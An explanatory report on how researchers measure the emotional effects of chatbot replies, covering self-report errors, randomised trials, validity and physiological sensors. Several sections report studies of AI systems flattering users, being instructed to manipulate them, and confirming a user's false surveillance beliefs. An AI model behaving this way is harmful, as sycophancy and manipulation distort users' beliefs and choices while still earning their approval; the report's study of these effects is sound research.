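# Measuring the emotional impact of AI responses without relying on self-report

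## What an emotional effect is and how a measure of it is judged

Chatbot replies can change how people feel, and researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction and AI safety want to know by how much, in which direction and for how long. They usually rely on self-report, which is any measure that consists of a person's own answer about their feelings, such as a rating, a questionnaire or a thumbs-up button. The alternatives include skin sensors, trained readers who label transcripts, records of what users do next, and follow-up over weeks. This report covers the emotions of people who use AI, not whether AI systems have emotions of their own.

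*I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) reviews research showing that bereaved people have used chatbots as listeners, companions, emotion coaches and simulations of the dead. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her father died in March, and it replies with condolences and a question about him. She reads the reply, and when the app asks her to rate it, she gives it five out of five.

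Her rating of five is weak evidence of how the reply affected her. She may have rated the prose or the chatbot's manners, not her own state. Nobody recorded how she felt before she read the reply, so the rating cannot show a change. Nobody knows how she would have felt after a different reply, or after an evening with her phone switched off. She might have given a five whether the reply calmed her or stirred her up. Any comfort might have lasted ten minutes or a month, and she might since have called her sister less often. *Remember You* (2026), a study of people who talk to chatbots that imitate a dead relative, found comfort mixed with dependence and wariness. One participant used an "AI grandma" to work through her guilt at having once thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. Participants also described a fear of investing feelings in a machine and getting hurt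 again, which often surfaced when the chatbot got a memory wrong.

### Where an emotion shows

Psychologists do not agree on what an emotion is. Scherer (2005), in *What are emotions?*, mentions a review that had already gathered more than a hundred definitions by 1981. There is more agreement about where to look. Winkler and Appel (2024), in *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli*, describe a minimal consensus on an experiential, a physiological and an expressive or behavioural component. Scherer divides the last of these into expression and action, which makes four places to look:

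- **Felt experience** is what the state is like for the woman herself, such as an ache or a sense of relief.
- **Bodily change** covers her heartbeat, sweating and hormones.
- **Expression** is what shows in her face, voice and movements.
- **Action** is what the emotion readies her to do, such as keep typing, close the app or ring her sister.

Scherer also counts appraisal, the rapid judgment that an event matters to one's own concerns, as part of emotion. He concedes that this is less settled, because many theorists treat emotion and cognition as separate systems.

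Scherer defines an emotion as an episode in which these parts change together in response to an event that matters to the person. Feeling is only one of the four parts. Scherer blames more than a century of debate on William James, who asked in 1884 what an emotion is but meant what a feeling is. Researchers studying chatbots can easily make the same mistake, since asking users how they feel measures only that one part.

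Researchers also describe a person's general state along two dimensions. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the state is, and arousal is how activated or calm the person is. Panic and listless gloom are both unpleasant, but panic is much higher in arousal. Scientists who measure valence and arousal are describing general feeling. Barrett (2016) warns that they are commonly misread as claiming that every emotion comes down to two numbers.

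Separating feelings by arousal can reveal effects that don't show in a combined score. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of an AI tool, the combined score for positive feelings did not change within either group. The researchers then split the score by arousal. Calm rose among people who had the tool, while vigour, the high-arousal part, did not change significantly in either group. The middle part, which the researchers labelled well-being, fell in the control group, and the tool protected its users against that decline. These effects were small.

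### How long it lasts

A momentary emotion is intense, brief and tied to an event. Moods are weaker and more diffuse, and in Scherer's scheme may last for hours or days. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion* adds that an emotion is about something, whereas a mood typically is not. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that many researchers distinguish emotions from moods but disagree about the criteria.

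Attachment lasts longer still. Scherer classes love as an attitude, a lasting disposition towards someone that makes strong emotions more likely when the two meet. If users become attached to a chatbot, the bond should work the same way, and a single-session measurement could easily miss it. Long-term wellbeing has to be measured over the longest period. In *When and Why Are Emotions Disturbed?*, Scherer points out that duration is central to the dispute over where normal grief ends and clinical depression begins. The bereaved woman's sadness may be no cause for concern tonight, but it might be if it is just as strong in two years.

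So each kind of state needs a measure that matches its time scale. Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MEM-STRESS*, used several measures in a four-week study of a stress-support chatbot with 60 adults. Participants rated their valence and arousal before and after each chat, and completed a perceived-stress questionnaire after every fourth session. Half of them also wore a ring that recorded sleep, heart rate and activity. Most of the ring's summaries were daily, so they could show a bad week but not a reaction to one message.

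Results on one timescale do not carry over to another. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either with a companion chatbot or on word games. The researchers found no significant difference in loneliness or social health, though on days 7 and 14 the chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a 28-day trial of daily ChatGPT conversations, reported that AI support shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. Rating a single reply could not have detected that shift. Even within one conversation, an overall score leaves out the order of events. Winkler and Appel note that a feeling that grew and one that faded can have the same average.

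### The effect as a comparison

An emotional effect, in the sense used from here on, is the difference between a person's emotional state after one AI response and the state the same person would have had after another response, or none. In symbols it is

Y(response A) − Y(response B)

where Y is the state on some scale, say distress an hour later. If A leaves the woman at 50 and B would have left her at 52, the effect of A relative to B is −2. The statistician Paul Holland set out the general form in a paper that built on work by Donald Rubin. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, insists that a cause has an effect only relative to some other cause. "The reply comforted her" is therefore an unfinished claim until someone adds what the alternative was.

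The grieving person reads only one of the two replies, so we can't observe how she would have responded to the other. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. With a light switch, we can flick it on and off and reasonably assume that the first flick doesn't affect the second. But reading reply A changes the person's state, so an experiment that then shows her reply B has to assume that the effect of A has worn off.

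What researchers can estimate is the average effect over many people, E[Y(A)] − E[Y(B)], where E stands for the mean over the whole population. They give A to some people and B to others and compare the two means. This works only if the groups would have looked alike under the same treatment. Holland shows what happens otherwise. If the effect is the same for everyone, the gap the researcher observes equals

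true effect + (mean of Y(B) among those who got A − mean of Y(B) among those who got B)

Suppose a chatbot lowers distress by 2 points, but the people who choose to use it would score 5 points higher on distress than non-users even without it. Users then score 3 points higher than non-users (−2 + 5 = +3), so a helpful chatbot looks harmful. Random assignment removes the 5-point difference, on average, because who gets the chatbot no longer depends on how distressed they are.

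Shimgekar and colleagues did not assign people to groups at random. Participants joined a group partly according to which flyer they had answered, and one flyer offered the chance to try a smart ring. Perceived stress fell by 14.2% in the ring group and by 3.6% in the other, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even a significant difference would have been hard to attribute to the chatbot's access to ring data, because people who answered the smart ring flyer may have differed from those who didn't.

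A comparison group is also needed because distress can change over time without a chat. Suppose two groups in a trial both start with an average distress score of 60. A week later, the group that chatted with a chatbot averages 50, and the group that only waited averages 52. The chat accounts for 2 points of the first group's 10-point drop, since distress fell by 8 points without it. Without the waiting group's scores, researchers would credit the chatbot with all 10 points.

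A real trial had more favourable results, at least at first. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 254 adults who had been through a breakup to either a survey alone or a survey followed by one session with a chatbot called *overit*. During the session, which typically took about 20 minutes, the chatbot challenged the user's beliefs about the breakup.

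| | Fall in distress with chatbot | Fall without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Menzel and colleagues, 7 days | 9.23 | 3.68 | 5.55 |
| Menzel and colleagues, about one month | 9.84 | 7.26 | 2.58 |

By the later date, the people who never used the chatbot had improved about three quarters as much as those who did. Menzel and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the chatbot may have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway. A third of the participants did not complete the one-week follow-up, and the estimates depend on assumptions about those people.

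What the difference means also depends on the comparison group. People who only fill in a survey have no conversation, so the 5.55 points include whatever people gain from 20 minutes with any responsive listener. *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025), a pilot trial with Afghan women, compared participants who talked to GPT-4 with others who talked to a simpler "supportive listener" or went on a waiting list. The comparison with the waiting list gives the effect of having the chat, while the comparison with the listener gives what GPT-4's replies add.

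Random assignment has limits. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists some that are specific to AI, such as people in the control group using a chatbot on their own or the developer updating the model halfway through. Averages can also mislead. Holland warned that if effects vary a lot between people, the average may be irrelevant to the person one cares about. In the breakup trial, distress among men fell by 14.7 points with the chatbot and 3.3 without it, while among women it fell by 7.4 and 3.8, so the overall figure fits neither group. This difference between men and women still needs to be confirmed, because the chatbot group included only 21 men and nobody had planned the analysis in advance.

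### What the AI did and what happened to the person

A process measure records what the AI does in a conversation, such as how often it flatters or appeals to guilt, while an outcome measure records what happens to the person. In the 28-day ChatGPT trial, a language model sorted the conversations by topic and put 43.1% of those in the "personal" group under emotional support and empathy. This process measure confirms that people discussed what the researchers had asked them to, but it does not show how they felt afterwards.

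The best evidence so far suggests that the first kind of measure may be a poor substitute for the second, although that evidence concerns beliefs and actions more than feelings. This is unfortunate, because transcripts are easy to collect and can be scored without upsetting anyone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports nine experiments with 10,101 people. In the experiments on public policy, a model explicitly instructed to manipulate used manipulative cues in 30.3% of its responses, compared with 8.8% for a model that had the same kind of hidden goal but no such instructions. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how much they influenced people.

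How a reply feels at the time can also differ from its later effect. Menzel and colleagues describe challenging a painful belief as uncomfortable by design, and some of their participants disliked the chatbot's directness. A reply that simply agreed with them might have felt better but helped them less by the following week.

### Judging a measure

Four terms from the theory of psychological testing cover most of what can go right or wrong with a measure.

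- **Reliability** is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when the thing it measures has not changed.
- **Construct validity** is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as the attribute it is meant to capture.
- **Convergent validity** is the degree to which different measures of the same thing agree.
- **Criterion validity** is the degree to which a score matches or predicts some outside standard.

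The reliability of an emotion measure is hard to judge because emotions change quickly. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems that people use together with AI, lists stability over time as one dimension of reliability, along with agreement between versions of a test and between its parts. If the bereaved woman gives a different answer an hour later, the scale may be unreliable, or she may feel different. Agreement between her answers to several questions asked at the same time is a fairer test.

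*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) follows the psychologist Samuel Messick in treating construct validity as a property of an interpretation, not of the instrument. A five-star rating may be good evidence that a user liked a reply but poor evidence that her grief has eased. Messick named two main threats to validity. The first is that a measure can leave out part of what it should cover, as a star rating leaves out the user's bodily response and how she feels over the following week. The second is that a measure can vary with something irrelevant. The breakup trial may be an example of this, because participants who never spoke to the chatbot, and so had no conversation to rate, still gave the app an average of 4.78 for empathy and support, compared with 6.26 from those who did.

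Agreement between measures is only partial evidence that they measure what they are meant to. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) also requires that a measure not track things unrelated to its target. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) notes that several indicators may agree because they share a bias. For example, if a polite person fills in two questionnaires after the same chat, politeness will bias both sets of answers.

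Criterion validity poses a deeper problem because it requires checking a new measure against a trusted one, as you would with a thermometer, and emotion research has no trusted measure. A skin sensor picks up arousal, but it also responds to novelty and deep breathing, and people frown when they concentrate as well as when they are angry. Winkler and Appel caution researchers against expecting anger, fear or sadness to each have a distinct bodily or facial pattern. In Scherer's view, capturing an emotion fully would require measuring all its components together, which nobody had done as of 2005. A better sensor would not solve the problem, because Scherer sees no way to access the felt part of an emotion other than asking the person.

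## Self-report: ratings, questionnaires and their errors

Nearly every study of chatbots and emotion asks people about their feelings. The value of their answers depends on exactly what researchers ask, how long after the event they ask, and what people think the answers are for.

### The main instruments

One of the most widely used mood questionnaires is the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, or PANAS, which the psychologists David Watson, Lee Anna Clark and Auke Tellegen published in 1988. It lists ten positive mood words, such as "enthusiastic" and "inspired", and ten negative ones, such as "upset" and "nervous". People rate each word from 1 to 5 for a period the researcher chooses, such as this moment, today or the past few weeks. Researchers add up the two sets separately, because someone can feel a lot of both or not much of either, and each total runs from 10 to 50. The positive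 words tend to describe high-arousal states, and "calm" is not among them. If a chatbot's reply left the bereaved woman of the previous section calmer but no more enthusiastic, her positive total might not change.

With the Self-Assessment Manikin, which Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang developed in 1994, people rate their emotions by choosing from rows of cartoon figures instead of words. In *Emotional Impact of Graphic Health Warnings on Tobacco Packaging*, for example, participants used three nine-point rows. The valence figures ran from frowning to smiling, and the arousal figures from sleepy with closed eyes to excited with wide eyes. The figures for dominance, the sense of being in control, ran from very small to very large.

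*The Cognitive Dimension and the Affective Dimension in the Patient's Experience* points out that pictures save people the effort of putting a feeling into words. But pictures can be hard to interpret. *As Strong as We Are United*, a study of women with breast cancer, added a verbal label at each end of every row because earlier participants had struggled, especially with dominance. It also cites very high correlations between the Manikin and an equivalent measure, 0.97 for valence and 0.94 for arousal, but both measures are forms of self-report.

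Other scales cover longer periods. On the eight-item UCLA Loneliness Scale, people rate how often statements such as "I lack companionship" apply to them. On the World Health Organization's five-item wellbeing index, they rate how much of the past two weeks they have felt cheerful, calm, rested and so on. To measure how much a person's reported state changes over a single conversation, researchers often have them rate valence and arousal just before and just after it, then take the difference.

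Companies also collect approval ratings inside their products. Users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which sends the company the full text of the conversation. These ratings come from real use and cost almost nothing to gather, but the buttons don't refer to feelings. The people who press them may also be atypical. Anthropic cautions that users tend to rate conversations that seem very good or very bad, so these are probably over-represented.

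### Where the answers go wrong

The psychologist Martin Orne wanted a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue. He gave participants stacks of sheets covered in sums and told them to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start on the next. They kept going for hours. When Orne asked why, they tended to say it must be a test of endurance or something similar. In *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1962), Orne argued that participants try to work out what a study is for and then help it succeed. He called the cues they rely on demand characteristics.

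Such cues can change reported feelings as well as behaviour. Orne and Karl Scheibe (1964) had two groups of people sit alone for several hours in an ordinary, well-lit room, without sensory deprivation. One group first signed a release form and saw an emergency alarm button, while the other was told it was a control group. The people who had seen the alarm reported more of the distress and confusion then associated with sensory deprivation. Someone who spends 20 minutes with a "support chatbot" and is then asked "How calm do you feel now?" gets a similar hint.

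People also have limited insight into why they feel as they do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their reactions by working out a plausible cause, much as an outside observer would. But they accepted that people know their own current emotions better than observers do. So "How do you feel?" is a much safer question than "Did the chatbot make you feel better?", which relies on the user for the causal inference that an experiment is supposed to provide.

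Ratings given after an experience are also subject to errors of memory. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had volunteers hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the volunteers did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water became slightly less cold. The longer trial involved more pain, yet 69% chose to repeat it rather than the shorter one. Kahneman's explanation is that people remember an experience mostly by its worst and last moments and largely ignore how long it lasted. By the same logic, a user might remember an upsetting hour with a chatbot fondly if it ended with a few kind sentences.

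After a longer delay, people may report what they believe they felt rather than what they remember feeling. *Belief and Feeling* (Robinson and Clore, 2002) proposes that people asked about a past emotion first try to recall details of the event. When the details have faded, they rely on beliefs about what such events are usually like, or about what sort of person they are. The paper cites studies in which women described themselves as more emotional than men in general or in retrospect, while reports made in the moment showed little or no difference. Similarly, a user who believes that machines can't comfort people may report a month later that a conversation with an AI gave them no comfort, even if it did.

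Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. In 1960 Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe published a scale for detecting it. The scale contains statements that are admirable but rarely true, such as never being irritated when people ask for favours, and anyone who agrees with many of them is probably giving flattering answers to other questions too. People may well understate how much they need a chatbot because admitting it is embarrassing. Politeness may also distort ratings. Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney (1999) found that people who had worked with a computer rated it more kindly when they answered on that same machine than when they used another computer or paper. A chatbot that asks users to rate it at the end of a chat recreates the same-machine condition.

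Finally, asking people how they feel can change the feeling. Karim Kassam and Wendy Mendes (2013) provoked anger or shame in volunteers and asked only some of them to report their emotions. Among the angry volunteers, those who reported their emotions had different cardiovascular responses from those who didn't. To detect this kind of effect, Richard Solomon proposed in 1949 that half of each group skip the first questionnaire, which doubles the number of groups. If those who skipped it end up in a different state from those who answered it, the questionnaire had an effect of its own.

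### The 28-day ChatGPT trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the largest experiments on chatbots and wellbeing, and its main outcomes were all self-reported. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment in full. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), covers both the experiment and an automated analysis of ChatGPT conversations.

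The researchers enrolled 2,539 American adults and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot: text, a neutral voice, or an "engaging" voice instructed to be more emotionally expressive. They also assigned each person one of three kinds of conversation. One group received a daily personal prompt, such as to reflect on what they were most grateful for, another received impersonal prompts, and a third could talk about anything. Combining the two assignments produced nine conditions, with roughly 109 people in each by the end.

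Participants rated their emotional state around each daily session, but the four main outcomes came from weekly questionnaires. These covered loneliness (the eight-item UCLA scale), socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that harms other parts of life. Even the socialising score, which concerns contact with friends and family, was self-reported.

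The table gives differences in final scores from the March 2025 version of the paper. All are adjusted for starting scores, and the voice comparisons are also adjusted for time spent with the chatbot.

| Outcome and scale | Neutral voice compared with text | Engaging voice compared with text | Each standard deviation of extra daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
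| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

These differences were statistically significant but tiny. The loneliness score is an average of eight answers, so one person moving one answer by one step changes that person's score by 0.125. A group difference of 0.04 would appear if about a third of the group each moved one answer by one step. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness (+0.03) and slightly less dependence (−0.06) than open-ended ones. A later version of the paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Voice and topic therefore seem to have made little or no difference that these questionnaires could detect.

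Participants chose how much to chat beyond the minimum, so the link between heavier use and worse scores, in the last column, is not an effect of random assignment. Loneliness may have caused some of the use. Phang and colleagues found that people who socialised less at the start went on to use the chatbot slightly more (correlation −0.09). Across all conditions, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks. The study had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Only 981 people, or 39% of those who enrolled, completed the study, and anyone who found the daily chats unpleasant had a reason to drop out.

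Several of the errors described above could have affected the answers. At the end of every survey, participants received details of mental health support. This was responsible, but it may also have hinted, a little like Orne and Scheibe's alarm button, that the researchers expected some harm. Everyone got the same hint, so it is unlikely to explain differences between conditions, but it could have affected the change over time. After a week of use, emotional dependence averaged 1.45 on its five-point scale, close to the lowest possible score. The questionnaires can't show whether few participants were dependent or few were willing to say so.

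The trial also compared some self-reports with other self-reports. For instance, people who trusted the chatbot more reported greater emotional dependence, but both scores came from questionnaires at the end of the study, and a person who tends to agree with statements would score high on both. The link between dependence and time spent is more convincing here because the researchers estimated time from message records. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint summary with MIT, cautions that self-reports might not capture users' true feelings.

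### When people approve of what harms them

These errors all concern how accurately people report their feelings. But even an accurate approval rating can mislead, because a user can sincerely like a reply that does them no good. The best experimental evidence comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with or flatter users too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

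In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the set-up. Both versions of the chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but one had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the reverse. Afterwards participants rated how far they had been in the right. They also rated three statements about repairing the relationship: that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves.

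People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses roughly 9% higher in quality and said they were more likely to return with similar questions. So a company that chose between the two versions by user ratings would have picked the one that left people less willing to repair the relationship.

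The other two experiments used imagined conflicts in which an online crowd had judged the person to be in the wrong. Participants read either a sycophantic or a critical reply, then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Of those who read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read a sycophantic one. The messages matter because they show something people did, though in an imagined situation, rather than how willing they said they were.

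In one of these experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated the supposedly human replies higher for quality and trust, but the label made no significant difference to how much the replies swayed their judgments. People can evidently give a reply lower ratings and still be swayed by it.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap came from flattery raising people's confidence and how much from criticism lowering it. People may also have rated the critical version lower for being harsh, since it was told to disapprove of whatever the user had done. Nobody established who had been at fault in the live chats, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers also measured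 judgments and intentions, not emotions. The experiments still show that approval and a socially important outcome can move in opposite directions.

Anthropic's researchers found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", which could lead users to form false beliefs, or to make judgments or act in ways that don't fit their own values. Examples include Claude confirming a user's theory that they were under surveillance, or scripting a whole series of messages to a romantic interest. In a random sample of 1.5 million conversations, severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in about one conversation in 1,300.

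To see how users felt about such exchanges, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A language model sorted them by severity. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average, and this held for beliefs, value judgments and actions.

Conversations got fewer thumbs-up than average when they showed signs of actions that users had actually taken and regretted, or of value judgments that users seemed to disown. For example, some users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then came back to say "I regretted it instantly" or "it wasn't me". The drop is less informative than it looks, because regret was often what led the model to flag a conversation, and people who are complaining rarely press thumbs-up. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs still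 scored above average. Most of those users showed no regret, presumably because they still held the beliefs, and users' ratings can't reflect harm they haven't noticed.

Ratings in this data apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who like being agreed with may be more likely both to have these conversations and to give a thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues reasonably argue that if users had found such exchanges obviously unpleasant, the ratings would have shown it. Since developers also use human approval to train models, the gap between approval and benefit can affect how chatbots behave as well as how researchers measure them.

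### What a well-placed question can do

Self-report is still worth collecting despite these errors. The bereaved woman's heart rate, facial expression and decision to keep typing don't reveal whether she feels comforted. If she says she feels worse and a sensor reading suggests she is fine, there is no obvious reason to believe the reading over her. Researchers can also avoid many of the errors by changing how they ask.

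Ratings of the present moment leave little for memory or general beliefs to distort. Random assignment helps with several of the other errors. Suppose that a person's rating is

R = Y + c + d

where Y is the person's real state, c is an error that is the same whichever reply the person got, and d is an error that depends on the reply. The average difference between people who got reply A and people who got reply B is then

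true average effect + (average d under A − average d under B)

and c has dropped out. If everyone understates their distress by 10 points, real averages of 50 and 52 turn into reported averages of 40 and 42, and the effect is still −2. Random assignment also removes the need for anyone to explain their own feelings. The researchers work out the cause by comparing groups, so Nisbett and Wilson's objection mostly falls away.

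The error that depends on the reply remains. If reply A is so warm that people feel they ought to report feeling better and lower their ratings by another 3 points, the reported effect becomes −5. Researchers can reduce this error by describing the study neutrally, not revealing what the other versions are like, and asking about feelings on a separate page instead of in the chat. Cheng and colleagues waited until the end to tell participants that the chatbot's stance had been assigned in advance. A comparison chatbot that is equally pleasant but offers no real support also helps, because participants are inclined to be just as polite about it. Even the shared error cancels only if the scale has room for it. When most people already score near the bottom, as they did for emotional dependence in the ChatGPT trial, the scale can hardly register a further fall.

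Self-report works best for questions about present feelings, asked in the same way of people randomly assigned to receive different replies. It can also show whether one group ends a month lonelier than another, if few people drop out and both groups have equal reason to be candid. It works much less well for finding out why someone feels as they do, how an experience felt weeks ago, or whether a reply was good for the person who liked it. If a researcher asked the bereaved woman whether the chatbot helped, her answer would mostly reflect her opinion of chatbots. It would be better to ask her how sad and how tense she feels just before and just after the reply, and to compare her answers with those of people who read something else.

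## Bodily signals: skin, heart, face muscles, pupils and brain

A researcher who wants to ask the bereaved woman how she feels while she is reading a reply has to interrupt her. Sensors can record her sweating, heartbeat and facial muscle activity as she reads, and she is much less likely to adjust these out of politeness. But few chatbot studies have used sensors. *Effects of AI Conversational Agents on Stress Reduction*, by Von Ahlefeldt, Margondai and colleagues, reviewed 34 trials of chatbots for stress from 2015 to 2025. Most of the trials measured stress with a questionnaire, and few measured bodily signals.

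### What the sensors record

The table gives typical response times, which vary from person to person. Sympathetic nerves belong to the branch of the nervous system that prepares the body for action.

| Signal | What produces it | How researchers record it | How fast it responds | What it mainly tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodermal activity | Sweat glands, under the control of sympathetic nerves | Two electrodes on the fingers, palm or wrist | Starts 1–3 seconds after an event | Arousal and effort |
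| Heart rate | The heart's own pacemaker, which nerves speed up or slow down | Electrodes on the chest, or a light sensor on the finger or wrist | From one beat to several seconds | Exertion and arousal, and valence to a lesser degree |
| Heart rate variability | Mostly the vagus nerve, which slows the heart | The same sensors, timing each beat | Needs about one to five minutes of recording | Regulation of the heart, which changes with stress, effort and breathing |
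| Facial muscle activity | Muscles that frown and smile | Electrodes above the eyebrow and on the cheek | Under a second | Valence |
| Pupil size | Muscles in the iris | An infrared camera | Starts within about half a second | Light first, then arousal and effort |
| EEG (electroencephalography) | Large groups of brain cells acting together | Electrodes on the scalp | Thousandths of a second | Attention and arousal, and valence much less certainly |
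| Cortisol | The adrenal glands, which release it as a stress hormone | Samples of saliva | Peaks roughly 20–30 minutes after stress begins | Stress, especially when other people are judging |

Electrodermal activity combines an overall level that drifts over minutes with brief rises, called skin conductance responses, that follow particular events. Only sympathetic nerves control the sweat glands, so the signal is a fairly direct sign of arousal, but it doesn't show whether the arousal is pleasant. Mental effort raises it too, so a confusing reply from a chatbot might raise skin conductance just as an upsetting one would. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) used skin conductance and mouse movements to predict when 32 people were struggling with factual survey questions. People answered 62% of the questions correctly when a language model helped them at the predicted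 moments, compared with 41% under control conditions.

*Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* describes skin conductance and pupil size as more specific to arousal, and heart rate and facial activity as more specific to valence. The link between heart rate and valence holds best in a laboratory, where people sit still and look at pictures. In daily life, physical activity such as climbing stairs changes heart rate far more than a chatbot reply does.

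Researchers often calculate heart rate variability from the gaps between successive beats. Suppose four gaps last 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds. Each differs from the one before by 50, 60 and 50 milliseconds, and the usual formula squares these differences, averages them and takes the square root:

√[(50² + 60² + 50²) / 3] ≈ 54 milliseconds

Higher heart rate variability usually means that the vagus nerve is more active, as it tends to be at rest. But the nerve's effect on the heart rises and falls with each breath, so speaking, which changes breathing, can alter the measurement regardless of what the speaker feels.

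Facial electrodes detect muscle contractions too slight to see, and they give the clearest sign of valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is) among the fast signals. They work best when people read silently, because speech moves the same muscles. Pupils shrink when a long reply on a white background makes the screen brighter, so researchers have to match the brightness of the replies they compare.

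EEG electrodes record a few millionths of a volt from the brain and much larger voltages from blinks and jaw movements. To make the brain's response visible, researchers usually average recordings from dozens of similar events. This works for pictures flashed on a screen, but a person's first reading of a particular message of condolence can't be repeated.

Cortisol changes too slowly to distinguish the effect of one reply from that of the next. In *Little evidence for a role of facial mimicry*, a study of whether stress passes from parents to their children, participants gave each saliva sample by keeping a swab in their mouth for two minutes without chewing. A sample taken after a 20-minute chat may reflect the whole chat and whatever the person was worrying about beforehand. Cortisol also falls during the day, so researchers should test the groups they compare at similar times of day.

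### From a raw recording to a comparison

To test whether a reply that names the woman's father arouses her more than a general message of condolence, researchers could attach electrodes to two of her fingers. They would record a baseline first, because people differ widely in how much they sweat. *In Situ Analysis of Electrodermal Activity from Students Learning* (2026), which compared learning from ChatGPT with learning from a printed text, recorded two to three minutes of baseline at the start, after a quiz and at the end.

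Talking itself affects bodily signals, so sitting quietly is a poor baseline for a spoken conversation. In *Stress Detection Using Wearable Physiological and Sociometric Sensors* (2026), participants answered neutral questions for two minutes before the stressful tasks. This made any later change less likely to come from speaking.

Shimgekar and colleagues ran into the baseline problem in their study of a stress-support chatbot. Among participants who wore the ring, heart rate averaged 76.4 beats per minute during chats, about 4 beats lower than in the hour before or the hour after. Physical activity may explain the difference, because people generally sit down to chat and may have been walking around at other times. The analysis didn't adjust for this. The chat average also came from 107 sessions, while the averages for the hours on either side came from 290, so they partly describe different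 occasions. The researchers did not credit the chatbot with the lower heart rate.

Researchers then line up the recording with the moment the reply appears. Since a skin response usually starts one to three seconds after its cause, they count only the rises that begin in roughly that window. Many chatbots display their replies word by word, which makes it hard to know when the woman reached her father's name. An experimenter can show the whole reply at once, or use an eye tracker to find out when she read the name.

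Researchers then remove artefacts, which are changes in the recording caused by something other than the reaction of interest. Typing moves the electrodes, so participants usually wear them on the hand they use less. Locking the text box for ten seconds after each reply would also help. Speech is harder to deal with because a deep breath before speaking can set off a real skin response, which filtering can't separate from an emotional one.

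The learning study discarded readings more than three standard deviations from the average, filtered out very fast changes and used a neural network to find the remaining artefacts. It then separated the slow level from the brief responses and subtracted the baseline. Hardware faults had already ruined 21 of the 44 recordings. Random faults only make a study less precise, but losing recordings because of movement could also bias the results, since distressed people may fidget more and excluding them would make a chatbot look gentler than it is.

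The last step is the comparison. Here are invented readings in microsiemens, the usual unit of skin conductance:

| | Just before the reply | Peak after it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply naming her father | 4.0 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| General condolence | 4.3 | 4.5 | 0.2 |

The peaks differ by only 0.1, but the responses differ by 0.4. Without the readings from just before each reply, the researchers would have missed most of the difference. They would also need to average the differences over many participants and vary which reply came first, because people react less as they get used to an experiment.

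### Why a signal does not identify an emotion

If the average difference stayed at 0.4, naming the father would be the more arousing choice, but the women in the study might have felt hurt, touched or merely surprised that the chatbot remembered. Reverse inference means concluding that a person felt an emotion because they showed a signal that the emotion sometimes causes. John Cacioppo and Louis Tassinary analysed the problem in 1990. Experiments usually establish how often a state such as distress produces a signal, but the researcher wants to know how often people who show the signal are distressed.

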